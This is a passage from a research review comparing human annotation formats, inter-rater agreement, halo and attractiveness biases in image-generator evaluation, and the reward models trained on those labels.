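If the skill-prompt averages, 0.575 for Likert and 0.69 for word-level marks, are treated as the reliability of one rater's score for an image, about 1.7 Likert raters match one word-level rater. Wiles and colleagues found that word-level marking took roughly 30 seconds longer per image, so it reaches the same reliability in less total rater time than adding Likert raters only if a Likert rating takes more than about 45 seconds.

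Whether word-level marks are a better use of time than additional Likert ratings depends on the workforce. Wiles and colleagues' raters averaged 89 seconds per answer across all formats, so the marks were probably worth the time there. Otani and colleagues' crowdworkers took a median of 18 seconds to answer two five-point questions. At that speed, a second or third Likert rating takes much less time than a set of word-level marks. The marks also show which part of the prompt the image doesn't match, a benefit this comparison leaves out.

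### How the format changed the winner

Wiles and colleagues also used the answers to rank the generators, calling one better only if a statistical test found a clear difference (p < 0.001). On the skill prompts, the formats mostly agreed, and Muse beat Imagen in all four. On the existing prompts they clashed, most sharply over Imagen. Each cell below names the winner:

| Imagen against | Word-level | Likert | Yes/no | Side-by-side |
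|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Muse** | Muse | no clear difference | no clear difference | Imagen |
| **SDXL** | SDXL | SDXL | no clear difference | Imagen |
| **SD1.5** | SD1.5 | SD1.5 | Imagen | Imagen |

Imagen ranked last by word-level marks but first in side-by-side choices. On these prompts, agreement as measured by alpha was highest for word-level marks and lowest for side-by-side choices. A developer who relies on alpha would therefore trust the word-level ranking, though high agreement doesn't prove that ranking is correct.

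Unsure answers may explain part of the conflict. On the existing prompts, raters were unsure about 44% of the word-level marks for Imagen and 41% for Muse, but only 20% for SDXL and 13% for SD1.5. In the yes/no format, the unsure share was similar for all four generators, at 31–37%. If an unsure answer counts as less than a full match, this lowers the scores of generators whose images raters found harder to judge.

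Wiles and colleagues traced other conflicts to prompts that are hard to judge in any format. For example, raters can't check "a bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" unless they know the Scottish soft drink. The researchers therefore selected a subset of "reliable prompts". A prompt qualified only if raters' disagreement was below half of the largest disagreement observed, for every generator and in each of the three formats that score single images. This left 531 of the existing prompts and 725 of the skill prompts.

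The filter helped more on the skill prompts, where all four formats now gave the same ranking of the generators and the average side-by-side alpha rose from 0.55 to 0.62. (The text of Wiles and colleagues' paper gives 0.49 and 0.54, which doesn't match the figures they list for each pair of generators.) On the existing prompts, side-by-side alpha rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, and the formats still disagreed about some pairs of generators. Since the filter didn't use the side-by-side answers, even the small gain suggests that some prompts are harder to judge in any format.

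Filtering out the prompts that raters disagree on probably leaves easier ones. In a stricter comparison of the prompts with the most and least agreement, the existing prompts averaged 54 characters when raters agreed and 173 when they disagreed. The high-agreement prompts include "a red motorcycle" and "five cats", while the low-agreement prompts often involve crowded scenes, specific named places or products, or written text. Filtering is reasonable for ranking generators with confidence, but it is riskier for training a reward model, because the model would get few examples of complicated requests, where a generator is most likely to need correcting.

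### Fitting the format to the attribute

Wiles and colleagues varied the format for a single attribute. Eldesokey and colleagues asked whether different attributes need different formats. Their six annotators all had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, and the same six worked in every format. For each kind of attribute, the researchers chose 30 prompts and generated images with three models. Alpha, with 95% confidence intervals, came out as follows:

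| Attribute | Format | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| **Artifacts** | Likert | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) |
| | Brush marks | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) |
| **Text in the image** | Yes/no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) |
| | Likert | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) |
| | Word-level | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) |
| **Landmarks, styles, named entities** | Yes/no | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) |
| | Yes/no with reference images | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) |
| | Likert with reference images | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

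Artifacts are visible defects such as a malformed hand. In the brush format, annotators painted over each defect, and the score was the share of the image they painted. The two intervals for artifacts don't overlap, so the difference in alpha is clear even with six annotators.

For text in the image, annotators using the word-level format marked each requested word as right or wrong. They also marked the gaps between words wherever the generator had added something. The score is

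max(0, correct words − bad gaps) / requested words

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign reading "OPEN 24 HOURS" and the generator draws "OPEN 24 24 HOURS". All three words are there, but one gap contains an extra "24", so the image scores (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. A yes/no question would not distinguish this sign from one covered in gibberish. Yes/no questions probably did worst here partly because annotators had to decide for themselves how large an error to allow before answering "no". The interval for word-level scoring lies entirely above the one for yes/no questions but overlaps the one for the five-point Likert scale, so its advantage over Likert is less certain.

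The third group of attributes requires knowledge that the annotator may not have. Annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time when asked whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named entity. This fell to 2.5% when a search tool showed them three reference pictures beside the generated image. Agreement, measured by alpha, also rose with the references, and rose again when annotators gave a graded similarity score instead of a yes or no, but the intervals for all three alphas overlap. If the alpha without references leaves out unsure answers, it covers only the cases that annotators recognised. In that case the references helped more than the alphas suggest, because annotators could also judge unfamiliar cases without agreeing any less. The references also change the task from recognising a thing to comparing pictures of it, so if the search tool retrieves the wrong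 landmark, annotators could all agree on a wrong answer.

Eldesokey and colleagues conclude that the format should match the structure of the attribute. Their final evaluation form uses brush marks for artifacts, word-level marks for text, graded similarity to references for landmarks, styles and named entities, and yes/no questions for facts such as whether an object is present. They kept the Likert scale for overall beauty. The results support this approach better than a general rule that finer questions are more reliable, since a graded scale beat yes/no questions twice. But the experiments cover only a few of the eighteen skills on the form. Eldesokey and colleagues chose yes/no questions for objects, counts and spatial arrangement because factual questions seem to have yes/no answers, but they didn't test alternatives for these attributes or for beauty.

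### Disagreement rates and the number of annotators

In addition to alpha, Eldesokey and colleagues report an extreme disagreement rate. This is the share of images whose highest and lowest annotator scores differ by at least 40% of the scale, which they count as two points on a five-point scale. For artifacts, the rate fell from 62.2% with Likert ratings to zero with brush marks. For text, it was 28.8% with yes/no questions, 18.8% with Likert ratings and 3.9% with word-level marks.

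These rates aren't directly comparable. On a yes/no question, a single "no" among six annotators puts the answers a full scale apart, while one dissenter on a five-point scale has to be two points away to count as an extreme disagreement. With brush marks, one annotator would have to paint at least 40% more of the whole image than another to differ by 40% of the scale. In a later run with partly different generators, average artifact scores were between 0.995 and 0.998, which means that annotators had painted less than 1% of the typical image. With areas this small, an extreme disagreement is almost impossible, whether or not people agree about the defects.

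The researchers also checked how many annotators each format needs. They repeatedly drew groups of k annotators from the six, computed alpha within each group, and plotted the average and range for each k. The range was narrow and stable for brush marks once groups had at least four annotators, but it remained wide for Likert scores of artifacts. They suggest that four or five annotators are enough when the format fits the attribute.

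Comparing formats at the same k is informative, but the recommended number of annotators is less well supported. Six people form fifteen different groups of four, six groups of five and only one group of six, and the larger groups share most of their members, so the range has to narrow as k approaches six. Adding annotators also steadies the estimate of alpha and makes the average score more reliable, but it doesn't raise alpha. By the formula above, if one annotator's Likert score for artifacts has a reliability of 0.39, the average of six has a reliability of 0.79, close to what a single annotator achieved with the brush.

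### A yes/no question before the score

Putting a simple question before the scale can also make a vague judgement more concrete. In *TerraVis*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied "world consistency", meaning whether an image respects real anatomy, physics and space. They first asked annotators whether the image contained any visible violation, a question they added to raise agreement, and then asked for a score from 1 to 5. They also defined the scale points by counting violations. For example, an image with one minor violation gets a 4, and one with one major violation gets a 2.

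Three crowdworkers with Masters status rated each of 4,500 images. Alpha for the five-point score was 0.686 on images from everyday captions and 0.513 on images from GenAI-Bench, a set of more demanding prompts. For the yes/no answers, Fu and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.603 and 0.555, respectively. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from alpha, so we can't tell from these figures whether the annotators agreed more on the question or on the score.

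The figures compare well with the alphas of 0.41 and 0.48 that Otani and colleagues obtained from Masters on everyday captions, but the attribute, generators and labels all differ. Fu and colleagues also report no control group that gave scores without the yes/no question, so the definitions of the scale points could account for any effect. The yes/no question could also raise agreement mechanically, because an annotator who has just reported no violation is more or less committed to a 5. The five-point score therefore partly repeats the earlier answer.

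### Comparing instead of scoring

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample to the low agreement on side-by-side choices in Gecko. In this study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, for four attributes (brush technique, colour, composition and artistic conception) and for overall quality. The design therefore fills all four cells of the table near the start of this report, with absolute and comparative judgements of both attributes and overall quality.

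Experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons had higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and attribute, and in all three categories for overall quality. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective attributes such as artistic conception. So for paintings, at least, comparing helped with both holistic and single-attribute questions.

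The Gecko and painting results are compatible because they measure different things. In Gecko, alpha measures agreement on individual choices. Zhao and colleagues' experts compared 612 pairs in each category, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons, and errors in single choices had largely averaged out before the researchers compared the rankings. A five-point scale leaves many of the 50 paintings in a category tied. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgements, which suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation.

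In total, the experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores. Each comparison may be quicker than a score, but the full set of comparisons probably still took longer. In a small survey with five raters, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that a comparison took 8 to 14 seconds and a direct rating took 25 to 29 seconds. Agreement in that survey varied widely by rater and method.

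A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss also pools many choices, so it can learn a sound ranking even when individual choices are unreliable. This works best when each image appears in many comparisons, as the paintings did. If each image appears in only one or two, the model must average over similar images instead, and the low agreement on individual choices matters more.

### Why higher agreement may not mean better labels

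The unit of analysis can change alpha even when the answers stay the same. Eldesokey and colleagues calculated alpha twice from the same word-level marks and got 0.89 for whole-image scores and 0.96 for individual words and gaps. To select reliable prompts, Wiles and colleagues also measured disagreement over different units: words in the word-level format, questions in the yes/no format and whole images in the Likert format. If they also calculated alpha over these units, part of the finer formats' advantage comes from comparing agreement on single words with agreement on whole images.

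Alpha for brush marks is also hard to interpret because a few images with large defects can produce a high alpha even when raters disagree about all the others. Suppose Meg and Owen mark artifacts in ten images. In nine of them, Meg paints 0.1% of the image and Owen 0.4%. The tenth has a melted background, and both paint 20%. The version of alpha that squares the distance between scores is then 0.999, although Owen marked four times as much as Meg in nine of the ten images. Without the tenth image, alpha is −0.89. The wide interval around Eldesokey and colleagues' figure for brush marks is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it.

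A finer format can also raise agreement by leaving out the question people disagree about. To give a Likert score for artifacts, an annotator has to find the defects, judge how serious they are and convert that judgment to a number. With the brush, the annotator only has to find and paint the defects, and a formula then treats area as seriousness. Two annotators may paint the same misshapen owl's wing yet disagree about whether it spoils the picture, and the brush marks don't record that disagreement. The formula may also weigh defects differently than most people would. If an annotator paints a six-fingered hand that covers 1% of a portrait, the image scores 0.99 by area. On Fu and colleagues' scale, the same image would get at most a 2, because any violation that affects the main subject counts as major, however small it is.

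Automatically written questions can go wrong in a similar way. In an example from Wiles and colleagues, the prompt ruled out cars, but the generated question asked whether there were cars. All four images received full marks in the word-level format and between 0.87 and 1 on the Likert scale, but only 0.5 to 0.67 from the yes/no questions, even though the raters may have answered perfectly consistently. Annotators can also agree with one another but disagree with the researchers' definition. Fu and colleagues count a picture of mice standing calmly beside a cat as a violation because the mice should be frightened, but all three of their annotators gave it a 5.

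In Gecko, the formats that people answered more consistently predicted their side-by-side choices about as well as the less consistent ones. On the reliable prompts, raters preferred the higher-scoring image 71.3% of the time with Likert scores, 70.9% with word-level marks and 71.8% with yes/no questions. This suggests that agreement is not a good guide to a label's value, though the test has two limitations. The filter may have removed the prompts on which Likert scores were noisiest, and the side-by-side answers are themselves unreliable, which limits how well any format can predict them.

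Wiles and colleagues built an automatic checklist like those described earlier and got a similar result. On the existing prompts, the checklist's scores correlated at 0.58 with human Likert ratings but only 0.43 with word-level scores. On the skill prompts, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.54. If Likert ratings were just a noisier measure of what the word-level scores measured, they should have been harder to predict. Perhaps the word-level scores were too close to the maximum to vary much, or perhaps a five-point rating is better than a count of words at capturing how much an error matters.

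None of these studies trained reward models to compare the formats. Agreement can't fully replace that test, because a model can average out random errors over thousands of images but will learn a bias that all annotators share. A direct test would give each format the same number of paid hours on the same images, train one model on each set of labels, and check which model best predicts the choices of people who did none of the labelling.

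## How far raters keep attributes apart

Annotators can rate an attribute consistently while letting another attribute influence their scores, for example by scoring an image higher for realism because they find it beautiful. To detect this, some researchers collect ratings of several attributes for the same images and check how strongly the ratings correlate. Others compare ratings of images that differ in attractiveness but as little as possible in quality.

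### Seven ratings for every pair

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, showed pairs of images from 14 open image generators to more than 40 AI researchers, who rated about 30 pairs each. For every pair, the rater said on a five-point scale which image was better overall and which was better on six attributes:

- aesthetics
- artifacts, such as stray sparkles or unrendered patches
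- anatomy, including the shape of objects
- composition, meaning the location and number of things
- object adherence, meaning whether the objects in the prompt are there
- style, including colour

The overall ratings followed aesthetics closely and correlated strongly with every other attribute except object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people. The correlation could also be weak because the images being compared rarely differed in object adherence. If both images show the owls that the prompt asked for, the rater calls them equal on object adherence and bases the overall preference on something else. An attribute like this could decide the preference whenever one image fails on it and still correlate weakly with the overall rating.

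Raters who preferred one image for composition also tended to prefer it for object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues called this link strong in an earlier version of their paper, but not in the version published at the AAAI conference. Part of the link is probably logical, since an image without owls can't show the right number of owls. Anatomy and artifacts were only weakly linked, perhaps partly because raters were instructed not to count deformed objects as artifacts. A misshapen wing therefore counted only against anatomy.

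These correlations can't show how much halo the ratings contain, because each pair had only one rater. Separating halo from a true link between attributes takes at least two raters per image, so that one person's aesthetics rating can be compared with another's anatomy rating.

Parthasarathy and colleagues compared part of their data with ratings from college students to check whether AI researchers have unusual tastes. The two groups' ratings of the same attribute correlated at 0.75 to 0.88. If the students rated the same pairs, correlating their anatomy ratings with the researchers' aesthetics ratings would give a first estimate of the halo effect, but the paper doesn't report that correlation.

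### Agreement about generators

Parthasarathy and colleagues had only one rater per pair, so they could not calculate agreement on each pair in the usual way. Instead, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha over all the ratings that each generator received. Alpha was well above zero for all seven questions, and lowest for style and artifacts, which raters often marked as not relevant.

This alpha measures how consistently some generators beat others, not how well people agree about an image. Suppose generators A and B compete on many prompts, and A makes the better image on 70% of them. Different raters judge different prompts, and none of them makes a mistake. Two randomly drawn verdicts on A agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the same is true of B. Half of all verdicts are wins, so chance agreement is 0.5. Alpha is therefore (0.58 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.16, which would make the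 raters look almost unreliable even though every verdict is correct.

A positive alpha for each attribute doesn't show that raters judged the seven attributes separately. If raters ignored anatomy and repeated their overall preference, the alpha for anatomy would equal the alpha for overall quality.

### Why the links were weaker in model ratings

Parthasarathy and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two vision-language models from 2024, the same questions. GPT-4o's overall ratings also correlated with aesthetics, but its ratings for different attributes barely correlated with one another. A few of Claude's attribute ratings correlated strongly, including those for aesthetics and anatomy. Unlike the human raters' overall ratings, Claude's also tended to favor the image with better object adherence.

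GPT-4o may seem to keep attributes apart better than people do partly because of how the questions were presented. The human raters saw all the rating scales on one screen, while each prompt for the models covered a single attribute. Separate questions leave less room for one answer to influence the next.

GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes may also have correlated weakly because they were noisy. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.7 between them would be measured as only 0.21. GPT-4o's attribute ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.34 to 0.50. In a separate test, Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered human bodies from a 3D model and gave half of them abnormal joint positions. GPT-4o distinguished the normal bodies from the distorted ones 51.6% of the time and Claude 52.0%, about the same as guessing, while a human evaluator did so 78.2% of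 the time. The test shows that a person can judge anatomy when little else varies, but not whether the beauty of an image would affect that judgement.

### Good generators and good images

Pooling images from better and worse generators also makes attributes correlate. *TIQA* (2026), a study of how well image generators draw text, separates this effect from differences among one generator's images. Human raters scored each image separately for overall quality and for the quality of its text. Across all images, the rank correlation between the two average scores was about 0.78.

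Part of the correlation between text quality and overall quality came from differences between generators. The generators with the best text also had the best overall quality, and the correlation between their average ratings was nearly perfect. But a strong correlation remained among images that the same generator made from the same prompt with different random seeds. This is reasonable for prompts that ask for a lot of text, because garbled words spoil the whole image. Some of the remaining correlation could also come from a halo effect that raters share.

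### Ranking real faces that people thought were generated

The attractiveness halo is the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024) examines it with photographs of the same people before and after a beauty filter, so differences between people can't account for a change in the ratings. In an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, participants briefly saw real faces and had to say which were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more often they judged it to be real.

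In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked whether attractiveness has a similar effect on the judgements used to train reward models. Their 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

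The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Neither could contain generation errors, so a rater who cared only about fidelity should have had little reason to favour the more attractive person. For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over the sets. The averages tended to be above zero whether participants were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Participants also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

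The attractiveness gap was larger when the instruction asked for aesthetic preference (one-sided p = 0.028). A two-sided test would give about 0.056, so the evidence that wording matters is fairly weak, though the direction is plausible. Otani and colleagues' rewording, described earlier, changed how well raters agreed, whereas this result suggests that wording can also change what the answers measure. Preferring an attractive face is a legitimate answer to the aesthetic instruction and counts against validity only under the fidelity instruction.

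The experiment can't fully establish that attractiveness caused the higher rankings. Real photographs also differ in lighting and sharpness, and a better photograph can make a person look more attractive. None of the photographs had a "blurry" label in the source dataset, but that rules out only the worst cases. Participants also rated attractiveness after the ranking, so having ranked a face highly may have led them to call it attractive. As in the study of image pairs, both answers came from the same person. About nine participants saw each set of faces, so one check would be to replace each participant's attractiveness ratings with the others' ratings of the same faces.

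### How large the effect is on a leaderboard

A small p-value doesn't show how much attractiveness matters. Mannering and colleagues estimated this by turning the rankings into a simulated leaderboard. Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect votes between pairs of images and convert them into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two competitors have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects A to win with probability

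1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale. After each vote, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result was unexpected.

The simulation had two competitors, real photographs and AI-generated faces. In one version, the researchers chose the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated face from each set. In the other version, they did the reverse:

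| | Attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones | Attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Average attractiveness** | generated 67.9, real 34.1 | real 63.5, generated 53.7 |
| **Lead, fidelity instruction** | generated by 117 | generated by 3 |
| **Lead, aesthetic instruction** | generated by 131 | real by 24 |
| **Lead, all participants** | generated by 124 | real by 12 |

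A 124-point lead means winning about 67% of the votes. A generator could gain this much on a leaderboard by drawing better-looking people, without drawing them any more accurately.

The attractiveness gap is 34 points in one version and 10 in the other, so the two versions aren't mirror images. A straight line through the two overall results puts the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when attractiveness is equal, or 53% of the votes. If that is roughly right, participants saw almost no difference in quality between the photographs and the generated faces. In that case, the simulation shows that attractiveness can decide a close contest, but not that it would outweigh obvious defects. The reported standard errors of 0.6 points, from 10,000 runs of the simulation, reflect only the random order of the votes. The uncertainty from having 47 participants is much larger. Mannering and colleagues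 describe the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness in leaderboards and don't claim to have measured distortion in a real one.

### The same preference in reward models

A reward model trained on such choices should learn to favour attractive faces too. To test this, Mannering and colleagues used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs. They scored the 16,000 edited images with several reward models, using the caption "a photo of a face". Making a face more attractive raised its score from all five models trained on human comparisons. The correlation between the strength of the edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. For every one of these models except ImageReward, no other attribute correlated more strongly with the score.

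Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest attributes for CLIP, a general model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Since several of the reward models started as copies of CLIP, this suggests preference training introduced the pattern. Mannering and colleagues also treated LAION's aesthetics predictor as a model without human preference data, and attractiveness didn't stand out there either. But LAION fitted that predictor to human ratings, so CLIP is the better control.

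Editing a face to look more attractive may also make it look younger or change its shape. PickScore's correlations with "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55) were almost as high as its correlation with attractiveness. The edits could also affect image quality. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models trained partly on real images. Its scores had a clear correlation with attractiveness, 0.35 in each of two datasets, although attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

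More detailed captions mostly weakened the correlation in the edited images. When each image had its own caption written by a language model, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward and tended to shrink for the other models. A bare caption such as "a photo of a face" specifies little that an image has to match, so general appeal may have more influence on the reward model's score.

### When the prompt asks for the opposite

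Optimising against a reward model shows how its errors affect images. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 as the reward for images that PixArt-α generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They optimised with ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise to raise the reward. A separate model, trained on human attractiveness labels, scored the results from 0 to 1. Before optimisation, the images followed the prompt well, with an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps, the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. The reward increased as the images moved away from the prompt, even though it was meant to include prompt alignment.

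Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, found similar behaviour beyond faces. They used a vision-language model to rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs so that they requested qualities annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or missing detail. Image generators produced one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. Given the rewritten prompt, a reward model should score the second image higher if that image has the requested qualities. The same vision-language model also judged which image fitted the rewritten prompt better, and its judgements agreed well with human ones (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

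The next table sets these results beside the correlations from the face-editing test:

| Reward model | Correlation with edited attractiveness | Accuracy on rewritten prompts | ROC-AUC on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageReward** | 0.30 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| **PickScore** | 0.64 | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| **MPS** | 0.49 | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| **HPSv2.1** | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| **HPSv3** | 0.52 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

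HPSv3 chose the wrong image more often than the right one. CLIP and BLIP, general image-text models that several of these reward models started from, had accuracies of 0.913 and 0.965, so the prompts weren't too hard for models of this kind. Training on preferences appears to have made the reward models less accurate.

The same problem appeared when only the emotion changed. Guo and colleagues generated happy images and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching image higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP scored it higher 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

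Generators trained on such rewards can inherit the problem even when the reward also includes prompt alignment. DanceFlux is a version of the FLUX generator trained on HPSv2.1 scores and CLIP scores, the latter for alignment. For about 64% of the prompts, its image for the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its image for the original caption did. It followed the rewritten prompts significantly less often than FLUX did.

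### Whether a taste for beauty is an error

One reply to these findings is that beauty is part of what people prefer, so a model of human preference ought to reward it. Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the reward models find pleasing images, as their developers intended, and that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default. They object when it does so even though a user has explicitly asked for something else, because they see an image generator as a tool for carrying out its user's intentions. They argue that overriding a request for an ugly or frightening picture pushes the user towards the taste of the majority.

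The reply is convincing for neutral prompts. If people comparing images for the prompt "a photo of a face" do choose the more attractive one, a reward model that ignores attractiveness will predict their choices less well. The reply is much weaker when the prompt asks for an unattractive face, because beauty then counts against an image, much as bright light does in a frightening scene. A model that adds the same bonus for beauty to every image can't represent this, whether it learned the bonus from holistic or attribute ratings.

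Neither study fully establishes what users want in these cases. Guo and colleagues checked which image matched the rewritten prompt, but didn't ask people who had written such prompts which image they would keep. Some users who request a blurry picture may still prefer a moderately sharp one. But such a preference can hardly explain HPSv3's result for anger, where the prompt asks for an emotion and one of the two images doesn't show it.

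With separate attribute scores, a developer could reduce the weight on beauty when the prompt calls for it. That would help only if the prompt alignment score is free of the halo effect. If annotators give attractive images extra points for alignment, some of the preference for beauty remains even when the weight on beauty is zero.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose a correction that works on a finished reward model. Their goal is for the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it. For other prompts, they replace the original score S with

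Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

where A is the predicted attractiveness of the face. They choose the two numbers β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The squared term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score. It measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, and is zero when the two are independent. The constant λ sets the trade-off between staying close to the old scores and removing the dependence between attractiveness and the new score.

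Mutual information is the two-variable case of the total correlation introduced earlier. For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). Mannering and colleagues estimated it from the data instead of assuming normality, but the formula gives approximate values. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09, or from 0.083 bits to 0.006 by the formula. These correlations imply that a face one standard deviation more attractive than average lost about a quarter of a standard deviation in score. Across four reward models and five generators, no correlation was above 0.11 after the correction.

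The method removes the statistical link between attractiveness and quality scores without distinguishing its causes. If a generator draws a face with misshapen eyes, the face looks less attractive and also deserves a lower quality score. Subtracting points for attractiveness cancels part of that deserved penalty. The correction also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which reflects the tastes of the people who labelled its training images. Mannering and colleagues showed that the scores changed little and the correlations fell. They didn't test whether the corrected scores agree better with careful judgements of fidelity, or whether a generator trained on them stops beautifying faces.

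### Preventing the bias when people rate images

Changing how people rate images could make a correction unnecessary. Of the five models, ImageReward gave scores that were the least strongly linked to attractiveness, and Mannering and colleagues suggest that its annotation process may be the reason. The instructions emphasised prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness over personal taste, and annotators described and scored the images before ranking them. In the face experiment, participants who spent longer on the survey showed less attractiveness bias, but this trend wasn't statistically significant.

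The explanation for ImageReward is a conjecture, since the five reward models also differ in their training images and underlying networks. ImageReward, for instance, is built on BLIP and PickScore on CLIP. The results on rewritten prompts give the conjecture little support. If the instructions had led annotators to set beauty aside generally, ImageReward should have clearly outperformed PickScore, whose annotators clicked the image they preferred. Instead, PickScore had higher accuracy and almost the same ROC-AUC. The instructions might still have reduced the effect of attractive faces in particular.

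Mannering and colleagues recommend trying multi-dimensional annotation, in which people rate several attributes separately, but they didn't test it. MPS was trained on preferences along several dimensions, yet attractiveness was still tied for the strongest correlate of its scores. This is a reason for caution, but the evidence is weak because a single correlation can't show which dimension the effect came through.

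A direct test could repeat the edited-image experiment proposed earlier, using faces with and without a beauty filter. Some raters would give each image an overall score, while others would score fidelity, prompt alignment and attractiveness separately. Beauty filters can smooth away detail, so the researchers would have to choose edits that leave technical quality unchanged. If the filter raised fidelity scores as much as overall scores, asking separate questions would not have removed the halo effect.

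## Training experiments that compare holistic and attribute labels

Attribute ratings that contain noise and halo might still be a better training signal than holistic ratings. Collins and colleagues tested this in two experiments by training reward models on both kinds of label. Holistic labels did better when the target was people's satisfaction ratings, and attribute labels did better when the target was artificial. AI models, not people, produced the attribute labels in both experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about per-attribute human ratings.

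### Satisfaction ratings for three uses

Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected the satisfaction ratings in *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*. They generated four images for each of 1,338 prompts, and nine annotators rated from 1 to 4 how well each image would work as a phone background, an illustration for a presentation or a T-shirt graphic. The annotators worked in three groups of three, and each group rated a given prompt's images for a different purpose, so every image has three ratings per purpose. For example, a picture of a hedgehog got 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background, 3, 2 and 4 for a presentation, and 4, 3 and 3 for a T-shirt.

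Dutta and colleagues found modest agreement when they compared one annotator's ratings with the average of the other two for the same purpose. Their adapted version of Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for phone backgrounds, 0.44 for presentations and 0.45 for T-shirts. When they compared the group averages for different purposes, alpha was 0.46 between presentations and T-shirts but only about 0.30 between phone backgrounds and either of the others.

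If the purpose made no difference, the alphas across purposes should be clearly higher than those within a purpose, because averages are steadier than single ratings. If any two raters' scores correlated at 0.3, one rater would correlate at 0.37 with the average of two others, while two averages of three raters would correlate at 0.56. For phone backgrounds, the alphas across purposes were lower than the alpha within that purpose, which suggests that people want different things in a phone background than in images for other purposes.

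The annotators also gave different kinds of reasons, which an overall rating does not record. For the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it", one gave a 2 because the image looked distorted, another gave a 3 because it matched the prompt, and a third gave a 1 because the words were missing.

Collins and colleagues averaged all nine ratings of each image, which gives the hedgehog 2.8, and then used a threshold to label each image good or bad. An image that suits a T-shirt but fails as a phone background gets a middling average.

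### One target, two kinds of model

Both kinds of model predicted whether an image was good. Collins and colleagues trained them on half of the prompts (roughly 2,500 images), used a quarter for validation and kept the last quarter for testing. They put all four images for a prompt in the same split, so no model could do well by memorising test prompts.

Each model received a list of numbers from CLIP summarising the prompt and another from the LAION aesthetics predictor summarising the image. CLIP was not used for the image because it captured beauty poorly in early trials. The holistic model was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that turned these numbers directly into a probability that the image was good.

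The attribute models were concept bottleneck reward models, with the two stages f and g described earlier. For f, Collins and colleagues trained the same type of network to predict attributes. For g, they used logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the predicted attributes through the function σ to get a probability. They fitted g to the same good/bad labels that the holistic model learned from.

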